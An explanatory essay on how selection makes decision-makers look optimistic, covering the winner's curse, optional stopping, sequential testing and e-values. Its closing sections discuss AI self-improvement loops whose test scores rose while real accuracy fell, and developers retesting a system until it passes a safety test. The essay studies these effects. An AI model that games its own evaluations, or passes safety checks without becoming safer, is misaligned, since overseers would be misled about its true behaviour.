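Risk-takers may seem optimistic only because of selection. Suppose a hundred lakes each have one owner, and all the owners consider releasing the same harmful fish. About 16 release them, having overestimated their value by about $1.5 million on average. The others have underestimated it by about $0.3 million on average. The two groups' average estimates are therefore $1.8 million apart, although all the owners are equally careful and none leans towards good news. Anyone with the same unlucky error would have released the fish. The other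 explanation is optimism bias, which means that some people lean towards good news whatever the evidence and will overestimate again next time.

### Choosing what you overrate

Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that even rational people tend to be overoptimistic about their own choices if they start with different beliefs from one another. Someone who picks the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances they overrate than underrate.

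Suppose people's beliefs about each action's chance of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, independently of one another. Someone who chooses the more promising of two actions gives it a 67% chance on average, while other people give it 50%. With nine actions to choose from, the chooser's average rises to 90%, while other people's stays at 50%. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), summarizing the model in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, note that the optimism increases with the number of actions and with the spread of beliefs.

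This is close to the optimizer's curse, but shrinkage does not correct it. People in Van den Steen's model believe they have already weighed the evidence correctly. They disagree because they have different priors, so another person's doubts give them no reason to change their minds.

The model also produces behaviour that looks like vanity. Someone who gave a project a 90% chance will blame bad luck if it fails, while an outsider who gave it 50% will blame the decision to pursue it. People also expect to do better than others, whose choices look worse to them. Van den Steen's earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), adds that two partners' estimates of their own contributions will often total more than 100%, and that these biases hinder learning. Santos-Pinto and Sobel similarly explain why so many drivers consider themselves above average. A driver who thinks parking matters most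 will practise parking and then do well on the skill they care about.

### Learning only from projects that went ahead

Van den Steen's model does not explain where the different beliefs come from. In *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2017), investors form their beliefs from experience, but they can see results only for projects that someone carried out.

In a version of Jehiel's example, each project costs $60,000 and is equally likely to return $100,000 or nothing. Good projects make either a good or a medium impression on an investor, with equal probability. Bad projects make either a bad or a medium one, also with equal probability. A project that makes a medium impression therefore returns $50,000 on average, and an investor who knew this would decline it.

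Jehiel's investors do not know it, so they average the returns on completed projects that give them a medium impression. If past investors went ahead on good and medium impressions, they carried out all the good projects but only half of the bad ones. So two-thirds of the completed projects that look medium to a newcomer succeeded. A medium project seems to be worth about $67,000, so the newcomer invests and loses $10,000 on average.

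The mistake depends on different investors getting different impressions of the same project. If everyone had the same impression, half of the completed medium projects would have failed, and newcomers would learn the truth. The mistake gets worse if past investors were rational, because they would have gone ahead only on good impressions. Every completed project would then have succeeded, and a newcomer would think medium projects never fail.

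Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested the model in *Everyday econometricians*. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22, and each investor saw only one of the dice. An investor who sees a 7 has a 21% chance of success. But if past investors each looked at one of the other dice and went ahead only on an 8 or more, half of the completed projects with a 7 will have succeeded. The participants knew exactly how the dice worked and could have calculated the true chances, but they relied heavily on past results and invested too readily. As the model predicts, the bias disappeared when investors' impressions were highly correlated, and naive investors did worse when an unbiased computer replaced one in three human players. In a second experiment, the great majority of participants were at least partly naive, though less so when the process behind the results was simpler.

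Jehiel's investors can be too optimistic even about projects they turn down. In another of his examples, success earns $1 million, failure loses $1 million, and both are equally likely. Each investor's impression is the true result plus a normal error with a standard deviation of $1 million. For an impression of −$1 million, solving Jehiel's equations gives a true chance of success of 12%, but the investor puts it at 28%. The investor declines the project but still overestimates it, because selection had distorted the evidence before the investor made any choice.

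### Six houses and a jar of money

Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova tested the simpler kind of selection in four experiments. People estimated house prices, job candidates' scores or the money in jars. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, their estimates were generally unbiased when they considered one option at a time, but they significantly overestimated the most valuable option in a set. The overestimate was larger when there were more options and when the options' true values were closer together.

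In one experiment, people saw the listings for six houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. The Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* reports that they overestimated the price significantly compared with people who were assigned a single house at random. For scale, if six houses had all sold for the same price and the typical error was $50,000, the highest of six independent estimates would be about $63,000 too high on average.

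In a later experiment, people overestimated the houses they would go on to choose even before choosing them, so they weren't just talking up a house to feel better about having chosen it.

In *From Noise to Bias* (2022), Feiler and Tong then varied the noise by giving some people information about new products that was more complicated but equally useful to a perfect reasoner. The added complexity made people's forecasts noisier and made people more overconfident about the products they chose to launch. Under some conditions, the overestimates led to such poor decisions that picking a product at random earned more.

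Choosing can produce overconfidence through biased reading of evidence as well as through selection. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, introduced entrepreneurs to a business opportunity, then gave them four pieces of information that favoured neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs tended to read each piece as support for whichever choice they were leaning towards, and so became more confident. This happened whether they finally accepted or rejected the opportunity, so the bias was not simply towards good news. The bias can begin before the final decision, so overestimates made before a choice do not rule it out.

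### Are entrepreneurs and chief executives different?

Boyle and colleagues cite a 1988 survey in which a third of entrepreneurs were certain that their own business would succeed, while only 11% were certain about a similar business. This is weaker evidence of an optimistic temperament than it looks, because everyone in the survey had already chosen to start a business. Most people who doubted their idea had not started one, and Van den Steen's model predicts that people who do start one will expect to do better than others.

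A better test measures optimism before the choice. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, followed the same people over several years and compared what they expected to happen to their finances with what happened. While still employees, those who later became self-employed overestimated their financial wellbeing by more than those who never did. They became even more optimistic once they were self-employed. The first result points to temperament. The second could reflect selection, with people choosing businesses they overrated, or the experience of working for themselves.

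Optimism also seems to reduce the earnings of people who start businesses. *Curb your enthusiasm* (2019), by the same researchers, found that self-employed people who had been more optimistic than average as employees earned about 30% less than those who had been less optimistic, after allowing for their earnings as employees. Among people who stayed employees, optimists earned more, so optimists are not simply less able. An unlucky error about one business would not explain why optimism before self-employment predicts lower earnings afterward.

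The best-known evidence about chief executives comes from Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) examined how chief executives of large American companies handled their own share options. An executive's job and wealth already depend heavily on the company, so it is usually sensible to cash in options early and spread the risk. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who persistently failed to do so as overconfident. These executives' investment spending depended more on how much cash the company had. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. When they announced one, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% for other executives, which fits Roll's hubris hypothesis.

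Malmendier and Tate also considered whether executives might keep options because of inside information, a taste for risk or a wish to reassure investors. Selection is harder to rule out. An executive who has overestimated one company, for whatever reason, will tend both to keep its options and to expand it. Holding the options for years shows that the belief lasts, but not that the same person would be too optimistic about anything else. Barron and colleagues similarly point out that researchers sometimes take entrepreneurs' optimism as a sign of hard-wired overconfidence, but people who learn only from completed projects would show the same optimism.

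Large projects raise the same problem. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the costs of 258 transport projects with their forecasts. Costs were 28% higher than forecast on average, and the forecasts were too low for almost nine in ten projects. The researchers blamed deliberate understatement more than honest optimism. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau replied in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that unbiased forecasts would also lead to overruns if planners used them to decide what to build. If planners chose the project with the lowest forecast from four that would actually cost the same, that forecast would be too low 94% of the time. Overruns alone therefore don't prove lying or optimism, but this argument doesn't show that selection caused most of them.

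Laboratory studies find that people favour good news, at least about themselves. UniDistance's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes an experiment in which people updated their beliefs about their own rank too optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they were about to learn it. The bias may therefore depend on the situation as well as the person.

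Many older studies of optimism are harder to interpret because they asked whether most people thought they were luckier than average. Some people really do face lower risks, so, as *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* points out, these studies cannot show which individuals are biased. *Unrealistic Optimism* discusses another explanation for the apparent optimism, in which people consider how common a misfortune is when they judge their own risk but overestimate how often rare misfortunes happen to others. They would then seem optimistic about rare events and pessimistic about common ones.

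### Telling the two apart

The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true.

| Evidence | Selection alone | Optimistic temperament alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's estimates, before anyone acts | Errors average zero | Future risk-takers are already too optimistic |
| Noisier information | Larger overestimates among those who act | No change in a person's bias |
| A fresh estimate by the same person, from new evidence | Correct on average | Still too high |
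| The same person's forecasts on unrelated matters | Correct on average | Too high |

The estimates of people who did not act are a useful check, but they should be too low on average. At the lake, an owner who holds back has underestimated the value of the fish by $288,000 on average, because the owners with the largest overestimates have all released them. If the fish were twice as harmful, so that few owners released them by mistake, the average underestimate would be only $55,000.

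The number of rivals is a weaker test. Selection raises the highest estimate as more people make one, but a larger group is also likely to include someone with a more optimistic temperament. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the same people repeatedly made the highest estimates.

Another person's opinion does not distinguish temperament from selection either, because it can remove both the first person's bad luck and their optimism. Feiler and Tong found that a second independent forecast of a chosen product greatly reduced overconfidence, even when both forecasters had the same information. A second forecast therefore works as a remedy whatever the cause. To test for temperament, the same person has to estimate again with new evidence and without relying on the old answer.

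Jehiel's model complicates the first and last rows. If people learn only from projects that went ahead, they may be too optimistic before they choose anything, and the bias may extend to every subject with a similarly incomplete record. The best tests of temperament therefore use questions where everyone can see the failures as well as the successes.

### When both are at work

Suppose the five lake owners differ in temperament. Their biases average $200,000 towards optimism, with a standard deviation of $600,000 between owners. Each estimate also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of $800,000. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is $1 million, as before.

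The highest of the five estimates is now $1.36 million too high on average. The shared optimism contributes $200,000 of this, and the other $1.16 million is the average for the largest of five errors, which divides in proportion to the variances. About 36%, or $420,000, comes from that owner being more optimistic than the others, and 64%, or $740,000, is bad luck. If the same owner made a fresh estimate of the same fish, it would still be about $620,000 too high, because only the bad luck would disappear.

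The chance that someone releases the harmful fish is 70%. If training removed every owner's lasting bias but left the random errors, the chance would fall to 43%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the chance would rise again if more people could act, reaching 96% with 30 trained owners.

### Why replacing the optimist may not help

If someone caused a disaster through random error, replacing them won't improve the group's next decision, because they are no more likely than anyone else to make the next large error. Even if they are an optimist by temperament, someone else can still make the largest overestimate. The table compares groups in which one owner guesses $1 million too high on average and the rest are unbiased. Every owner's guess also has the original random error of $1 million.

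| Number of owners | Chance of releasing the harmful fish, with the optimist | After an unbiased owner replaces the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 75% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 82% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Replacing the optimist helps a lot when that person decides alone, but hardly at all in a large group. With five owners, it would be better to keep the optimist and require a second owner to approve, which would cut the risk from 75% to 31%.

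The second-highest estimate still tends to be too high, though. *The One That Got Away* describes how people choosing among many options similarly overestimate the one they almost chose, and so regret not choosing it.

People who build advanced AI may rate its dangers lower than people who decline to, but such a gap could come from temperament, selection, commercial interest or better information, so a low estimate alone does not show that a developer is an optimist or even that the estimate is wrong. To separate temperament from selection, it would help to have risk estimates that researchers recorded before they chose an employer, including researchers who turned down similar jobs. It would also help to compare these researchers' forecasts on unrelated questions with the results, and developers could re-estimate the same system's risk after new tests. Jehiel's effect needs a separate check,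 because people can learn how released systems behave in public use but not how systems that companies held back would have behaved.

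## Can one actor make the same error alone by reconsidering a decision?

A second estimate can expose an earlier mistake, but it also gives someone who rightly held back another chance to act by mistake. At the lake, a decision to hold back can be reversed at the next review, but releasing the fish is permanent.

### Twelve fresh reviews

Suppose the lake has a single owner, who considers whether to release the harmful fish once a month for a year. Each month the owner ignores the earlier estimates and makes a new one from new evidence, with an independent error of the original size. At each review, the owner has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to release the fish. The formula for N actors also applies to N reviews, so the owner has an 87% chance of releasing the fish during the year, the same as if twelve owners had each considered it once.

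One person's reviews are seldom this independent. An owner who rereads the same report will repeat the same error, and temperament carries over from month to month. Suppose each review has a random error of $800,000, and owners also have lasting biases, typically $600,000 in size and as often pessimistic as optimistic. Twelve reviews then lead to a release 65% of the time on average. An owner with a $600,000 optimistic bias releases 99% of the time, and an equally pessimistic owner does so 24% of the time.

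### Keeping the earlier evidence

Suppose a careful owner keeps the old estimates, averages them with the new one at each review, and releases the fish if the average is above zero. The average becomes more accurate with each review, so the chance that it is above zero falls from 15.9% after one review to 7.9% after two and 2.3% after four. But the owner could release the fish at any of these reviews, so the risk is the chance that the average is *ever* above zero.

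The average is above zero exactly when the running total of the estimates is. That total is a random walk, which here falls by $1 million per review on average, with a standard deviation of $1 million. A formula from the mathematician Frank Spitzer gives the chance that such a walk never rises above its starting point. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances that the total is positive after one, two, three or more reviews, then:

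P(total is never positive) = e^−(p₁/1 + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …)

Almost Sure's *Spitzer's formula* (2023) explains the divisions by 1, 2, 3 and so on. If each review is randomly assigned a next review, possibly itself, and each is used exactly once, following the assignments sorts the reviews into closed loops. The chance that the walk is never positive equals the chance that no loop has a positive total. On average there are 1/n loops of length n. In a long series, the numbers of loops of different lengths are almost independent, and the chance that no loop of length n has a positive total is close to e^(−pₙ/n). Multiplying these chances gives the formula.

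Janssen and van Leeuwaarden (2007), in *On Lerch's Transcendent and the Gaussian Random Walk*, apply it to normal steps like the owner's. The first four terms are 0.159, 0.039, 0.014 and 0.006, and the rest add 0.005. The sum is 0.222. Since e^(−0.222) is 0.80, the owner has a 20% chance of ever releasing the fish, even if the reviews never stop.

About four-fifths of that risk comes from the first review. If the owner doesn't release the fish then, the first estimate averages −$1.29 million, and the second would have to outweigh it. So the chance of a release at the second review is 3%, compared with 16% for an owner who starts afresh. If the owner waited until the fourth review before making any decision, the risk of ever releasing the fish would be about 3% instead of 20%.

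The next table shows how the risk depends on the size of the harm.

| True value, in standard deviations below zero | One review | Twelve fresh reviews | Any number of reviews, averaging all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 99.8% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 98.8% | 47% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 87% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 24% | 2.4% |

Reconsidering is worthwhile for an owner who keeps all the evidence. In the earlier pair of species, one is worth $1 million to the district and the other costs it $1 million. The running average for the good species will eventually be above zero, so an owner who keeps reviewing will release it. The average gain from the pair rises from $683,000 with one review to $801,000 with unlimited reviews. With twelve fresh reviews, the average gain drops to $126,000 because the owner usually releases both species.

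### When some of the past is lost

Most people and organisations fall somewhere between these cases. A company might forget why it rejected a proposal once the staff who studied it leave, or a new manager might insist on reassessing it without using the earlier estimates. The table gives the risk over twelve reviews if the owner averages the estimates but discards them all at regular intervals.

| When the owner starts afresh | Chance of releasing the harmful fish |
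|---|---|
| After every review | 87% |
| After every second review | 71% |
| After every fourth review | 48% |
| After every sixth review | 36% |
| Never | 20% |

If the owner forgets past estimates even occasionally, the probability of releasing the fish keeps rising toward 100%. An owner who starts afresh after every fourth monthly review has an 86% chance of releasing the fish within three years. The probability also rises toward 100%, but more slowly, if the owner always averages the latest four estimates. That average has a 2.3% chance of being above zero at any given review, and the owner gets four new, independent estimates every four months.

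### Looking until the result is significant

Scientists who check their data during an experiment face a similar temptation. They can keep checking and stop when the data first support a given conclusion, which is called optional stopping. A result is usually called significant at the 5% level if a result at least as extreme would occur at most 5% of the time when there is no real effect, but that figure assumes a single look at the data.

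In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of repeating a significance test more times as data accumulate. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives their results for normally distributed data, with a test after each new pair of subjects.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect |
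|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Although these researchers keep all their data, their risk would approach 100% with unlimited tests, whereas the owner's levels off at 20%. A result is significant when the average is at least about two standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the threshold moves toward zero, which is the true value when there is no effect. The owner's threshold stays at zero, $1 million above the true value of the fish, so the running average becomes less and less likely to reach it.

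A species worth exactly nothing would be closer to the scientists' case. Almost Sure shows that the chance that the running total is ever positive then depends only on the number of reviews, as long as the errors have a continuous, symmetrical distribution. For twelve reviews it is 84%, even if the errors have heavy tails. Releasing this species would do no harm, but one that does slight harm is nearly as likely to be released.

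Ludbrook complained that laboratory researchers often run a few more experiments when a result is not quite significant, and continue until it becomes significant or they give up. They were surprised when told this was bad statistics.

### What a Bayesian can ignore

Many Bayesian statisticians think the researchers have a point. Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior probability for the same data whether the researcher planned the sample size in advance or stopped collecting data once they liked the result. Jeffrey Rouder illustrated this in 2014 with simulated experiments, half of which had no real effect. Each experiment stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds remained accurate. Among experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of an effect, about ten had a real effect for every one that didn't.

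The two sides answer different questions. Armitage and his colleagues calculated how often repeated looks give a false alarm when there is no effect, while Rouder checked what share of alarms are false. In the example with the pair of species, unlimited reviews raise the chance of releasing the harmful one from 16% to 20%, but they also raise the chance of releasing the good one from 84% to 100%. The share of released species that are good therefore falls only from 84% to 83%. An owner who applied Bayes' theorem to all the estimates would, on average, correctly give a released species an 83% chance of being good.

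Because a release can't be undone, another review has some value even when the average is slightly above zero. If waiting does little harm, the owner should wait for stronger evidence rather than act at the first favourable moment.

The Bayesian argument also needs a prior that describes what the person really expects. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), de Heide and Grünwald point out that researchers often use a standard prior for convenience. Under one popular prior for a coin of unknown bias, the chance of heads is about ten times as likely to be within one percentage point of 0% or 100% as within one point of 50%. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses $1 in the second. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use the prior.

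In de Heide and Grünwald's simulations, imperfect priors did little harm when the sample size was fixed, but much more when researchers could stop collecting data whenever they chose. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that people mean at least three things when they say that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. They may mean that the stopping rule doesn't affect the calculation, that the resulting odds are accurate, or that false alarms stay rare, and a method that succeeds in one of these senses can fail in another.

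### A limit on false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm, however long someone keeps looking. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) explains it as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new piece of evidence, at odds that would be fair if there were no real effect. The gambler cannot borrow, so the money never falls below zero. If there is no effect, the chance that the gambler ever has $20 or more is at most one in 20.

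Suppose every gambler stops on reaching $20. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average, so the average amount at the end is at most $1. The gamblers who reach $20 contribute at least $20 times their share of all gamblers to that average, and the rest contribute at least zero, so at most 1/20 of gamblers can reach $20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this result as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that nobody has to choose a sample size beforehand.

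The lake owner could bet that a species is worth +$1 million rather than −$1 million. Each estimate of x million dollars multiplies the gambler's money by e^(2x), which is how many times more likely that estimate is for the good species than for the harmful one. The money reaches $20 when the estimates add up to about $1.5 million. An owner who waited for this would release the harmful species at most 5% of the time. The actual figure is about 1.6%, because the total usually overshoots the threshold. The owner would still release the good species, but after an average of 2.4 reviews instead of 1.25.

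This guarantee depends on the bets being fair when the fish are harmful. If every estimate relies on the same mistaken report, the bets aren't fair, and the gambler can get rich even if the fish are harmful.

### Thresholds set in advance

Anyone who sets the date of the last review in advance can use a less strict threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate one, but warns that continuing to review after that date may remove the protection.

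Medical trials usually take this approach. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson introduced it to doctors in a two-page note. If researchers analyze a trial's data ten times, using the 5% significance level each time, the false-positive rate is nearly 20%. Using the 1.07% level each time brings it back to 5%. McPherson stressed that researchers should specify the number and timing of the analyses in the trial's protocol. Later methods let researchers divide the 5% unequally among the analyses. American and European drug regulators endorsed this in 1998, although many trials still don't meet the standard.

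Ludbrook compared a chemical solution with rainwater for keeping cut roses fresh. With an overall error rate of 5%, the test favored the chemical solution after 11 pairs of roses. With a rate of 1%, it ended after 23 pairs without finding a significant difference. Researchers who can set the error rate after seeing the data can apparently choose which conclusion they reach.

A strict threshold can protect even an owner who forgets every earlier estimate. If that owner released a species only when a monthly estimate exceeded $1.19 million, twelve reviews would carry the same 16% risk of releasing the harmful species as one review with a threshold of zero. The good species would still have a 99.9% chance of passing at least once. However, the owner would have to remember the rule and stop after twelve reviews.

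### Language models that keep what scores better

Some AI systems now make repeated decisions of this kind automatically. They propose changes to their own instructions or code, test each change on a small set of tasks, and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) examines how misleading these scores can be.

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, small language models from the Qwen family rewrote the instructions they used to classify questions, sort messages from bank customers or solve school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test items, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 other items not used in these choices.

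The final scores overstated accuracy on the other items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank messages, 16-item scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The first rewrite often helped, because the models had started with a one-sentence instruction. In separate runs where the researchers scored every proposal on the 600 items, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced.

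Hu and Tang expected that stricter rules for accepting changes would help, but none they tested beat the simple rule over whole runs. One rule took into account how harmful rewrites had been in earlier runs, and another chose a rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, these two rules finished 2.1 and 1.6 points behind the simple rule on average, though both differences could be due to chance. A conventional significance test rejected so many good changes that 7 to 12 points of improvement on question classification were lost.

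The reused items may explain why the simple rule did comparatively well. A version that scores well by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score on the same items. This acts like a higher threshold, an effect Hu and Tang call "lock-in". It may keep out harmful changes, but it could also keep out real improvements. Using new items in every round would remove the current version's advantage. If every rewrite were slightly harmful, the program would then keep adopting some of them, and accuracy would decline even though each adopted change looked like a gain. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried new items, with only three runs, the final improvement was no larger than with reused ones.

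Shawn had reported better results for a strict rule based on the betting game. When one large improvement was available among many useless changes, 30% to 42% of the changes the simple rule accepted did not help, while the betting rule accepted the real improvement and nothing else in five runs. When there was no real improvement, the simple rule made 13 to 21 changes per run and the betting rule made almost none. Strictness helps when good changes are large and rare, but Hu and Tang's results show that it can also reject moderate gains. They did not test Shawn's rule in their main study and did not find the loss of accuracy that Shawn saw in the weakest model.

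### Retesting a system until it passes

An AI developer whose system fails a safety test could run the test again. If the system is unchanged, all the results are evidence about the same system, so the developer should combine them. A developer who discards each failure and releases the system after its first pass is in the same position as the forgetful lake owner.

More often, the developer will change the system before retesting it. The retest then measures a different system, so the earlier failure is weaker evidence about it. The more likely the change was to fix the problem, the weaker that evidence is.

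Suppose a test passes 84% of safe systems and 16% of unsafe ones, and its errors are independent each time. A developer starts with an unsafe system, changes it after every failure, and releases the first version that passes. If every change fixes the problem, the released version is unsafe 16% of the time. If half the changes do, it is unsafe 27% of the time, and if only one in ten does, 65%. A developer whose changes never work will eventually release an unsafe system. Requiring each version to pass two independent tests would cut the 27% to 5% and the 65% to 21%.

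Limiting the rate of false acceptances for each proposed change does not limit their number over a whole series. As Shawn acknowledges, a 5% limit per change still allows an average of one false acceptance for every 20 useless changes. A developer who expects to test many changes therefore needs a stricter standard for each one.

The errors may also stop being independent if the developer uses the test's failures to decide what to change. The system's test score could then rise without the system becoming safer, much as the bank-message scores rose without any gain in accuracy. Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and latest versions on items the process has never used to choose between versions. With 64 such items, the reported improvement was right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. Detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.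 A developer who then used those items to choose the next change would need a new set for the next check.
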